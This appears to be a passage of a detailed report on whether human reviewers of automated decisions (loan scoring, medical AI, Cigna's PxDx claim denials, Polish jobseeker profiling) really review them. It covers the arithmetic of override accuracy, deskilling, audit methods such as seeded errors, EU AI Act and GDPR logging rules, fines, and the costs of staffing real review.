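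The effect of general AI training is less clear. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an American trial, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, whereas the trained doctors in Pakistan improved a great deal. Training may explain part of that difference, but the two trials also used different doctors and cases. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which examined reviews of the field in 2026, found that they mostly recommend education and similar remedies without bringing together evidence that these work.

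Teaching people about a system's own failures looks more promising. In an experiment on personnel selection, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, participants who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly. Those who checked more thoroughly also tended to make better choices. But the clinicians in the knee study had seen examples of the AI's wrong diagnoses and been warned not to trust it when its stated confidence was low, and they still made more mistakes in the low-confidence cases. All twenty clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

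The knee clinicians saw examples of faulty advice, but they did not first practise making decisions with it and then learn which ones they had got wrong. Such feedback might have shown them that they were less independent than they believed. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such data. The bank could have its officers decide old files with scores known to be wrong, then show each officer which wrong scores they had accepted. This proposal is reasonable but has little direct evidence, because none of these experiments tested that kind of practice.

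Explanations did little to help clinicians catch AI errors in a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. The clinicians diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased models lowered accuracy by more than 11 points without explanations and by about nine with them. An outside doctor quoted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* observed that the explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. Sound models with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points.

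The Joint Research Centre's experiment went further by showing the discrimination openly in its explanations. The screen listed each characteristic with its grade, so participants could see a double plus next to "male" and a double minus next to "female". They followed this system as readily as the fair one. They may have misunderstood the grades, or understood them and not objected.

The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In the personnel selection experiment, participants who were reminded in writing that they were responsible for the decision did not check more thoroughly than others. A written reminder is a weak form of accountability, and having to defend a decision to the applicant might have a stronger effect. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they put its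 interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Likewise, a loan officer who is accountable only for defaults has little reason to look for loans that were wrongly refused.

### When does an override help?

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make decisions worse by overturning too many correct outputs. Suppose that the software recommends either approving or refusing each loan, and that one of the two is right. Let a be the share of recommendations that are correct, d the share of wrong recommendations that the officer catches, and f the share of correct recommendations that the officer wrongly overturns. After the review, the share of correct decisions is

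a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

The first term covers the correct recommendations that the officer leaves alone. The second covers the wrong ones that the officer puts right, since with only two outcomes the opposite of a wrong answer is the right one. Subtracting the system's own accuracy, a, leaves a change of (1 − a)d − af. The officer therefore improves accuracy only if

d/f > a/(1 − a).

An officer's overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. If the system is right 95% of the time, the officer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the system is right 99% of the time, the officer must be more than 99 times as likely.

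The table applies this to an officer who reviews 1,000 files and catches 60% of the wrong recommendations, which would be a good result in most of these experiments. The last column shows how many correct recommendations the officer can overturn without lowering accuracy.

| System accuracy | Minimum d/f | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations the officer can overturn before accuracy falls |
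|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 200 | 120 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| 90% | 9 | 100 | 60 | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |
| 95% | 19 | 50 | 30 | 30 of 950 (3.2%) |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 6 | 6 of 990 (0.6%) |

The clinicians in the knee study easily met this condition. The AI was right in about 91% of readings, so the threshold was a ratio of about 10. The study's totals imply that clinicians with AI advice reached the right answer in about two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of those where it was right, a ratio of roughly 100. This is why the clinicians and the AI together, at 96.4%, did better than either alone. Review can help even when reviewers fail to correct about a third of the system's errors.

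The condition gives all mistakes equal weight, but a bank or a legislator may consider some worse than others. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong approval, an officer who reviews refusals that are right 95% of the time needs a ratio of only a little over 6 to do more good than harm.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups of applicants. A score that is right for 95% of all applicants might be right for only 70% of those with short credit histories. In that group, the officer needs a ratio of only 2.3. An officer who knows about this weakness can override the score fairly freely for that group and rarely elsewhere. This is another reason for a competence rule to require knowledge of the particular system.

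### When the system is better than its reviewer

As systems improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs they could wrongly override. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination was less accurate than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people, but better than either alone when it did not. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) argue that wrongly overriding the AI may be a bigger problem in that field than accepting its errors.

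A system can be much more accurate than its reviewers. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in which its diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system imitates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47% (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026).

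The study does not show that the best available human would do worse than the system, because hospitals would normally send the hardest of these cases to specialists, who did not take part. But in April, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) described another study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, in which an AI model also diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did.

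Suppose a hospital appoints one of Microsoft's generalists to review the system's diagnoses of the hardest cases. The generalist is a qualified doctor, trained on the system and with full authority to overrule it, so the appointment would satisfy most of the competence rules described earlier. If this doctor substituted their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the system, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. Always deferring to the system would keep accuracy at 83%, but the doctor's review would not improve it.

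To be useful, the doctor would have to recognise which of the system's diagnoses are wrong. Microsoft's study does not show how well doctors can do this, because they worked separately from the system and did not review its diagnoses. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that a blood test contradicts that diagnosis. If the system is right 83% of the time, the doctor would have to be about five times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a correct one to improve on its accuracy. In practice the ratio would need to be higher, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

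A competence rule for such systems should require reviewers to know which of their disagreements with the system are worth acting on. It cannot sensibly require them to make better decisions than the system overall. The loan officer may predict defaults less accurately than the score does and still be right to override it after finding someone else's debt in the applicant's record, or after receiving bank statements that the software never processed. A general feeling that the applicant is reliable is a much weaker reason, because the score is probably better at that kind of prediction.

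This also means a regulator should not treat frequent overrides as a sign of competence. If a system is 99% accurate, an officer who overturned one refusal in ten to show independence from it would almost certainly do more harm than good.

Another option is to change what the reviewer sees. The researchers in the knee study calculated that if they had withheld the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to correct, clinicians would have been misled 41.7% less often and would have lost only 3.2% of the useful corrections. Their total errors, however, would have fallen by just 8.6%. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that withholding weak predictions helped when the human made better decisions than the AI, but that showing every prediction was better when the AI made better decisions.

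### What accuracy leaves out

Supporters of human review can reply that it has other purposes. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with several kinds of fairness, including non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. A very accurate score may still disadvantage one group of applicants or be wrong about someone in unusual circumstances, and it cannot take responsibility for a refusal.

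The evidence on discrimination gives this reply only modest support. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, human review did not prevent discrimination by the generic system, and some professionals overrode the fair system to select the kind of applicant they preferred. Removing gender from the system reduced gender bias, which review had not done, but nationality bias persisted. The simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* suggests that the fairer choice depends on whether the human or the AI is more accurate. When the human was more accurate, the human alone was also fairer than any combination in which the software withheld some predictions. When the AI was more accurate, at least one such combination was as fair as the human or fairer.

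Unusual circumstances provide a stronger argument, because even a system that is right 99% of the time cannot consider a document it never receives, such as a recent immigrant's foreign bank statements. An override based on such evidence is likely to be right, so it can also pass the accuracy test. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their value lay in judging an applicant's specific situation. They had no chance to show this in the experiment, because the system could process everything they were told about the applicants.

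A reviewer can provide accountability without improving accuracy. An applicant may reasonably want a person to listen to them, explain the refusal and answer for it, even if that person agrees with the score. This takes abilities the experiments did not measure, such as asking the right questions and giving honest reasons. The reviewer must also have actually considered the case and been able to decide differently, not just be named as the person responsible.

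These purposes justify keeping a competent person in some decisions where that person would rarely correct the system. The bank should then be clear about the officer's task. If that is mainly to hear applicants and look for missing information, 20 hours of lessons on language models would be poor preparation.

### Competence after appointment

A reviewer who is competent when the bank appoints them may become less competent by working with the system. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before the centres began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

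The decline is more worrying because the 19 doctors were highly experienced. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the association remained after the researchers took patients' age and sex into account. But the study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the decline, and it covered only one AI system and 1,443 examinations. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they noticed its mistakes. The two are related, since a doctor who overlooks a growth will not notice that the AI has overlooked it too.

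A loan officer could lose skills in a similar way. After three years of seeing a score at the top of every file, the officer may be worse at judging a self-employed applicant's accounts than when they were hired. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* assumes in its model that reviewers lose this ability precisely when the system is good, because they then have little occasion to use it. If so, reviewers who work with the most accurate systems would gradually become the least capable.

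The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary competence, which most naturally means they must still have it years later. Repeating a course on the software would not be enough if a loan officer had lost the habit of judging applications. Experts who commented on the colonoscopy study called for performance monitoring and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. A bank could provide such practice by hiding the system's score in a few files each week until the officer had reached a decision.

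## How can an outsider tell real review from hollow review?

The most reliable way to find out whether a reviewer really assesses cases is to slip in cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Organisations more often point to training certificates, override rates or time per case. These are easier to collect, but a hollow review can look respectable on all of them. Outsiders also struggle to get any of this evidence, because the law requires few records of what a reviewer saw and did.

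### Certificates and minutes

A training certificate proves that the loan officer took a course and perhaps passed a test. But the bank chooses the course and can make the test easy, and a software update can make the certificate out of date. A missing certificate is more informative, since an officer who was never taught what the score measures probably cannot interpret it.

Time per case is better evidence, but it identifies hollow review more reliably than real review. An officer who closes a file after four seconds has not read the payslips, but one who keeps it open for twelve minutes may not have read them either. If a regulator started checking times, the bank could disable the "approve" button for the first few minutes, which would lengthen the logged times without making anyone read more. Averages can also mislead, because an officer who spends one minute on easy files and half an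 hour on hard ones may have the same average as a colleague who spends six inattentive minutes on every file.

Very short review times drew attention to the US health insurer Cigna. According to internal documents, its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, which ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. The system compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not consider medically necessary. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, whose team created the system, said its output was "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

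Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

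The number of claims is harder to explain away than the average time. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a scorecard that ProPublica saw. Even working forty eight-hour days on nothing else, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. That may be enough time to confirm that a diagnosis is not on a list, which is close to how Cigna describes the task, but not to open a patient's records and judge whether a test was medically necessary. An outsider can make the same calculation knowing only how many cases an organisation decides and how many reviewers it employs.

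Workloads are rarely so extreme. Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a 2024 ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Some of the company's doctors objected that they could not handle these cases properly in that time. An outsider could not settle that disagreement without seeing the cases.

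Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023, and a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the system themselves. The judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He decided only whether the claim was plausible, not what the doctors had done.

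The judge also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated their claims. Patients who receive a denial letter signed by a doctor cannot tell which process produced it, so they may sue over the wrong one.

Plaintiffs can eventually get the records through litigation. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained, and the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case could go ahead as a class action. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

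### Written reasons and override rates

A written reason is good evidence of a real review if it contains information the system did not have. The note "Foreign bank statements show a regular salary, but only for five months" suggests that the loan officer opened the statements, while "Risk too high" only restates the score. But reviewers can copy a plausible sentence from one file to the next, and a language model can now write a specific one from the applicant's documents in seconds, so even a detailed note no longer proves that the officer read anything. An auditor could ask the officer to explain a few of that morning's decisions without looking at the notes.

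Polish job centres used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the category, and an on-screen message warned them that the system recorded every change. They did not have to give reasons for accepting the software's choice, so hollow reviews went undocumented.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of the categories. Almost half of the counsellors had changed at least one, but that figure overstates their independence. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, so 0.58% amounts to one or two changes per counsellor. A later article, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), puts corrections at below 4%, which is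 still low.

Very few overrides may mean either that the system is good or that reviewers rely on it too much, as DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes. In Poland, the short interviews that counsellors held with jobseekers make over-reliance a more likely explanation. In December 2014 the interviews took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen required questions. In 2015, 69% took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

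The override rate also missed decisions that counsellors made themselves. The software asked why a jobseeker had difficulty finding work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors chose whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition". Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third category, whatever the score, although that category offered hardly any support. A counsellor who entered answers to steer the result had in effect decided the case, but the system recorded an accepted recommendation.

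Staff who accepted a recommendation did not necessarily trust it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others treated its result as one part of a broader assessment. A national average of 0.58% does not separate these groups, or show whether the cause was automation bias, heavy caseloads or fear of inspection. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) argues that research has concentrated too much on cognitive limitations, and finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how Polish staff oversaw the tool.

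Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, not a statute, specified which personal data the job centres could use. The government withdrew the system the following year. The Tribunal's objection did not rest on these records and would have applied equally if every counsellor had reviewed every case carefully.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

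Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 3% wrong, which makes 300 errors and 9,700 correct outputs. Reviewer A catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct outputs. That makes 180 good overrides and about 49 bad ones, or 229 in total. Reviewer B reads nothing but overturns 229 outputs at random to make the figures look healthy. Since 3% of all outputs are wrong, about 7 of B's overrides correct an error by chance. Reviewer C approves everything.

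| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Errors caught | 180 | 7 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 49 | 222 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 169 | 515 | 300 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 79% | 3% | – |
| Expected finds among 20 seeded errors | 12 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not tell A from B and would probably worry most about C. Yet B does more harm than C, because random overrides mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. A minimum override rate set by a regulator or manager would encourage reviewers like C to behave like B.

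Checking a sample of overrides would expose B quickly. Out of 20 overrides, A would be right about 16 times and B probably once or not at all. This check can't assess C, who has no overrides, and it wouldn't expose a reviewer who corrects only obvious mistakes and accepts the rest. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to examine the outputs they accepted or plant errors in the outputs they review.

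### Planting errors

With 20 seeded errors, the difference between A and B is easy to see. If B continues to override at random, B has about a 63% chance of finding none of them and a 29% chance of finding exactly one. A has about a 98% chance of finding at least eight. But 20 errors are too few to distinguish reviewers whose error-detection rates are closer together. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would find ten on average, and A's results would often vary by two or more from one test to the next.

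The test also has to include correct outputs. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors and look better than A.

A seeded error must be one that people can agree is wrong. The bank can plant a score based on another person's debt, or a file in which the software has misread the applicant's income. The Polish counsellors would have been much harder to test this way. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put about 20% of jobseekers in the first category, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, without a statistical analysis of what people needed. A tester could still have planted a wrong date of birth, but had no reliable standard for showing that someone belonged in another category.

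The bank can also make the test too easy by planting only obvious errors, announcing the week of the test or quietly halving the officers' workload. Fictional applicants may stand out because their documents are too tidy. Officers may learn to spot one kind of planted mistake and miss others, so the mistakes need to vary. A regulator could reduce these problems by supplying the files itself and sending them on an ordinary working day. The planted cases must never lead to a real refusal, which is easier to ensure with fictional applicants than with altered scores for real ones.

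A malfunction sometimes serves as an accidental test of reviewers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study of US child welfare screeners who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time the software showed some incorrect scores, and the screeners were less likely to follow those than correct ones. They could consider other information and override the tool, and according to the summary, experience of deciding without an automated system makes this kind of correction more feasible. An organisation that finds a bug in its software could likewise check what its reviewers did with the faulty outputs, to learn how they behaved when nobody had told them about a test.

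### Second opinions and appeals

High agreement between two independent reviewers does not show that their review is real, because reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly. Suppose two reviewers like A work separately on the same 10,000 cases and every error is equally hard to spot. They will agree on about 97.6% of the cases. Two reviewers like B, who override at random, will agree on about 95.5%.

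Comparing which cases two reviewers override is more useful. With two reviewers like A, about 47% of one's overrides would also appear among the other's, compared with about 2% for two reviewers like B. An organisation could fake this overlap by letting the second reviewer see what the first one did. Even real overlap proves only that both reviewers noticed the same things, and both may lack the same information, like Uber's two reviewers.

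Successful appeals show that some decisions were wrong, but few people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Most of these bills were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew that many patients would pay rather than argue. In a letter to Cigna, a congressional committee chair cited an overturn rate on appeal of about 80% for a different kind of decision, denials of advance approval.

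If both of those percentages applied to 1,000 refusals, 50 people would appeal and 40 would win. The organisation could truthfully say that 96% of its refusals stood, while a critic could point to the 80% of appeals that succeeded. Neither figure shows how many of the other 950 refusals were mistaken, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An auditor would have to re-examine a random sample of the uncontested refusals to find out.

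The appeal may also be superficial. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer outside the company then found the test medically necessary. A statistic based only on internal appeals would have counted the original refusal as correct. An organisation can also distort the figures in the other direction by granting every appeal without asking what went wrong, which costs little if hardly anyone appeals.

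### The EDPS checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes several of the stronger tests. It recommends that organisations measure how often reviewers detect errors as well as how often they override the system, and regularly report both figures to management. It also proposes "red team" exercises, in which someone regularly injects anomalies and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. It limits these exercises to situations where they do not affect individuals or make reviewers perform worse.

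Under the checklist, organisations should also periodically test how reviewers decide without the system. This test shows whether the loan officer can still assess an application, but not whether the officer does so when a score is available.

The EDPS also recommends analysing a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In the example with 10,000 cases, a random 10% sample would contain about 17 wrong decisions after A's review, 30 after C's and 52 after B's. An auditor who could establish the right answer in each case could therefore tell the three reviewers apart. At twelve minutes per file, the audit would take 200 hours, so an organisation may be tempted to check only that the log entries are complete.

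Other items concern working conditions. Reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while they oversee the system, and those who make emotionally demanding decisions should get "cool-down" periods. All reviewers should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. For decisions with serious effects, at least two people should review the case independently, and the organisation should record how often they disagree.

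None of this binds the loan officer's bank. The EDPS wrote the checklist as a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and states that it is "not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool". It does not set a pass mark for error detection or a number for the workload quota, so an institution could tick the workload box with a quota of 160 files a day, or the anomaly box after a test that anyone would pass. The answers stay inside the institution unless it shares them or a supervisor asks for them.

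Even so, outsiders can use the checklist to decide what to ask. A regulator would learn more by asking the bank for its error-detection rate, and the files used to measure it, than by asking for training certificates. If the bank had never measured the rate, it would struggle to show that its human reviews work as it claims.

### What the law makes visible

Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a bank that says its loan refusals fall outside Article 22 needs some evidence that its loan officers really make the decisions, and a regulator can order the bank to provide relevant information. But the GDPR does not specify what that evidence must be, and it does not expressly require a log of which documents the officer opened, how long the officer spent on them or why the officer agreed with the score.

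The right of access gives applicants a narrower view. They can ask for the personal data the bank holds about them, which would normally include an officer's notes on their application. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why a bank's employees consulted their data, though usually not which employees did so. An applicant might discover that nobody opened their bank statements before the refusal. That would be unusually direct evidence of a hollow review, and the applicant could get it without first proving that the decision was solely automated. But the applicant can obtain only records that the bank has kept, and a record that someone opened a document does not prove that they read it.

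The *EU AI Act* will require more systematic logs for credit scoring from December 2027. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Under Article 26(6), the deployer must keep any logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

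The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for someone who contests a decision. Van Terheyden's successful review came seven months after his blood test, by which time an organisation that deleted its logs at six months could have lost the relevant entries.

For most systems, these provisions do not expressly require a record of what the reviewer saw or did. One can argue that overrides are relevant to monitoring the system, since a bank that never learns which scores its officers reject will miss an important warning. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for acceptances and weaker still for reading time or the documents an officer consulted. Providers can also respond that legislators could have required logs to identify loan officers, as they did for reviewers in remote biometric identification. VDE, a German technology association, notes that those logs must identify the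 people who verify a match. Even the biometric rule requires only the reviewers' identity, not what they looked at or why they agreed.

There is also a practical gap, because Article 12 covers the AI system's logs and the loan officer may read payslips in a separate database. The scoring software can record that it displayed 85.96% and that the officer clicked "approve" three minutes later, but not whether the officer opened the payslips in between. Someone would have to combine the logs of both systems to reconstruct the review.

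A European standard on logging could make the duty more specific. The draft, prEN 18229-1, was published in May 2026 and is aimed mainly at providers, like the draft on human oversight. Its table of contents lists a clause on events that help deployers monitor a system. This clause could cover overrides, but the only heading that mentions people "involved in review" is in the part on biometric identification. An earlier version covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to the Serbian standards body ISS, but oversight now has its own draft. This split makes it easier for a log to meet the logging standard while recording little about the oversight described in the other.

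*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft was at public enquiry in June 2026 and a related international standard had reached its final draft, but neither was finished.

Until the rules are clearer, a bank can obtain much of the missing information through its contract with the software company. DLA Piper suggests that buyers ask which logs will be available, whether they can reconstruct the path to a decision, and whether the system stores overrides and the reasons for them. To detect hollow reviews, the bank should ask for the same information about acceptances, including which parts of the file the officer opened before agreeing. Such detailed records also let the bank monitor the officer closely, so it would need to limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

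## Do the rules give organisations a reason to staff real review?

Real review costs an organisation far more than paying someone to do almost nothing, which can still look compliant. The maximum fines are high, but a regulator has to discover the lack of real review before it can impose one, so the risk of a penalty probably does not yet outweigh the savings.

### What ten minutes cost

Suppose the loan officer's bank makes 10,000 lending decisions a month. A real review takes ten minutes and a hollow one takes ten seconds. An hour of an officer's time costs the bank €40, including taxes and overheads. These figures are assumptions.

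| | Real review | Hollow review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Hours per month | 1,667 | 28 |
| Cost per decision | €6.67 | €0.11 |
| Cost per year | €800,000 | €13,000 |

Real review costs the bank about €787,000 a year more than hollow review. If each officer spends 140 hours a month on files, real review requires twelve officers, while hollow review requires one officer for less than a day a week.

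The bank gets some of this money back through better decisions. Reviewer A in the earlier example reduced wrong decisions in 10,000 cases from 300 to 169. If the bank's officers did equally well, the bank would pay about €500 for each mistake prevented. Avoiding a bad loan of €5,000 could easily be worth that, but avoiding a wrong refusal may not be, because the bank gains only the profit on one small loan. A bank guided by profit would therefore check approvals more carefully than refusals, although refused applicants need the check more.

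The remaining reason to pay for real review is legal risk. Let p be the chance that someone proves the hollow review in a given year, and L the total cost to the bank if that happens, including fines, damages and lawyers. If only money matters, the bank will prefer hollow review whenever

pL < €787,000.

The table shows how likely detection must be before real review becomes cheaper. The first two amounts come from fines described earlier, which were for other failings, so they only give a sense of scale.

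| Cost to the bank if caught | Yearly chance of detection at which real review pays |
|---|---|
| €492,000 (Hamburg credit card case) | Never, even if caught every year |
| €5 million (Foodinho, 2024) | 16% |
| €15 million | 5.2% |
| €20 million | 3.9% |

The bank can only guess at p. In the cases described earlier, no regulator fined an organisation solely because its reviewers did poor work, so the bank could reasonably guess that p is below 4%. But hollow review becomes riskier the longer it continues. Five years of it would save about €3.9 million, which is less than a single €5 million fine. Regulators may also consider how much money a breach saved when they set a GDPR fine.

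The bank could also cut the cost of real review by limiting it to refusals. If 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, reading those files carefully costs €240,000 a year. Careful reading pays for itself, compared with clicking through the same refusals, once the chance of a €20 million penalty reaches about 1.2% a year. Unreviewed approvals would still need a legal basis, though approved applicants rarely complain.

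### The sanctions

A company that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, which include assigning competent overseers, can be fined up to €15 million or 3%. For a bank with a turnover of €500 million, the percentages equal the fixed amounts. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million under the GDPR and €300 million under the AI Act.

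A data protection authority can also order a company to stop processing data unlawfully. Such an order may worry a bank more than a fine would. If the bank could not use its scoring software until it had hired and trained twelve officers, it might have to turn away business for months.

The AI Act caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of the two amounts, a reduction the GDPR does not offer. The July 2026 amendments extended this lower cap to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A lender with 300 employees and a turnover of €100 million would risk a fine of at most €3 million. If it handled as many applications as the bank in the example, the yearly chance of detection would have to exceed 26% for the AI Act fine alone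 to make real review worthwhile.

Public bodies might not face fines, since both laws let each member state decide whether to allow fines against them. A job centre in a country that has ruled out such fines would risk court orders and bad publicity instead.

The AI Act does even less to enforce the AI literacy duty in Article 4. The original list in *Article 99* of provisions that carry the €15 million maximum fine did not include Article 4, and the 2026 amendments did not add it. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement of the Act, so they can punish a breach of Article 4, but they choose how severely. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* reports that, under European Commission guidance issued before the amendments, an internal record of attendance was enough and companies did not have to issue certificates. Proof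 that poor training had led to an incident would count against the company.

The European Union's amending regulation makes an exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, such as a product that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the AI Office can impose the higher fines for a breach of any applicable provision, even one missing from the list. A company that develops such a recruitment tool and also uses it to hire its own staff could therefore risk a €15 million fine for neglecting AI literacy. The bank does not face this risk because it only uses another company's software.

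### Who would find out?

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. Market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with EU law, enforce most of the AI Act. For credit scoring by a bank, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The data protection authority may therefore examine whether a loan officer really made a decision, while the financial supervisor examines whether the bank gave the officer the means to make it.

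Data protection authorities have had their powers since 2018, but the AI Act's authorities are less ready. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, nine countries had designated both required types of authority, twelve had made some progress and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

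CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an undated law firm article, says instead that every country has notified its authorities. The figures may measure different things, since a government can name an authority before the law gives it any powers. The number of authorities also does not show how many have staff who could test a loan officer's competence. The authorities have until December 2027 to prepare, because the duty to assign competent overseers does not apply before then.

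Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can help, but the 2026 amendments made their route less direct. An equality body that suspects a bank's officers of confirming discriminatory scores must now send any request for documents under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the bank if necessary. The equality body keeps any power that other laws give it to ask the bank directly. The AI Act gives it access only to documents created or kept under the Act, so if the bank never measured how many errors its officers catch, there will be no such figures to request.

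### What a refused applicant can do

Applicants can complain to a data protection authority for free, and can go to court if the authority rejects the complaint. OQ did this in the SCHUFA case and won more than seven years after she applied for her loan. Few people would spend that long on €5,000, so a bank can expect few such cases.

The GDPR also entitles people to compensation for financial loss or for harm such as distress. But the Court of Justice has held that the applicant must show that the breach caused some damage. That is difficult after a token review. If a careful officer would have refused the loan too, the applicant has lost no money through the officer's carelessness.

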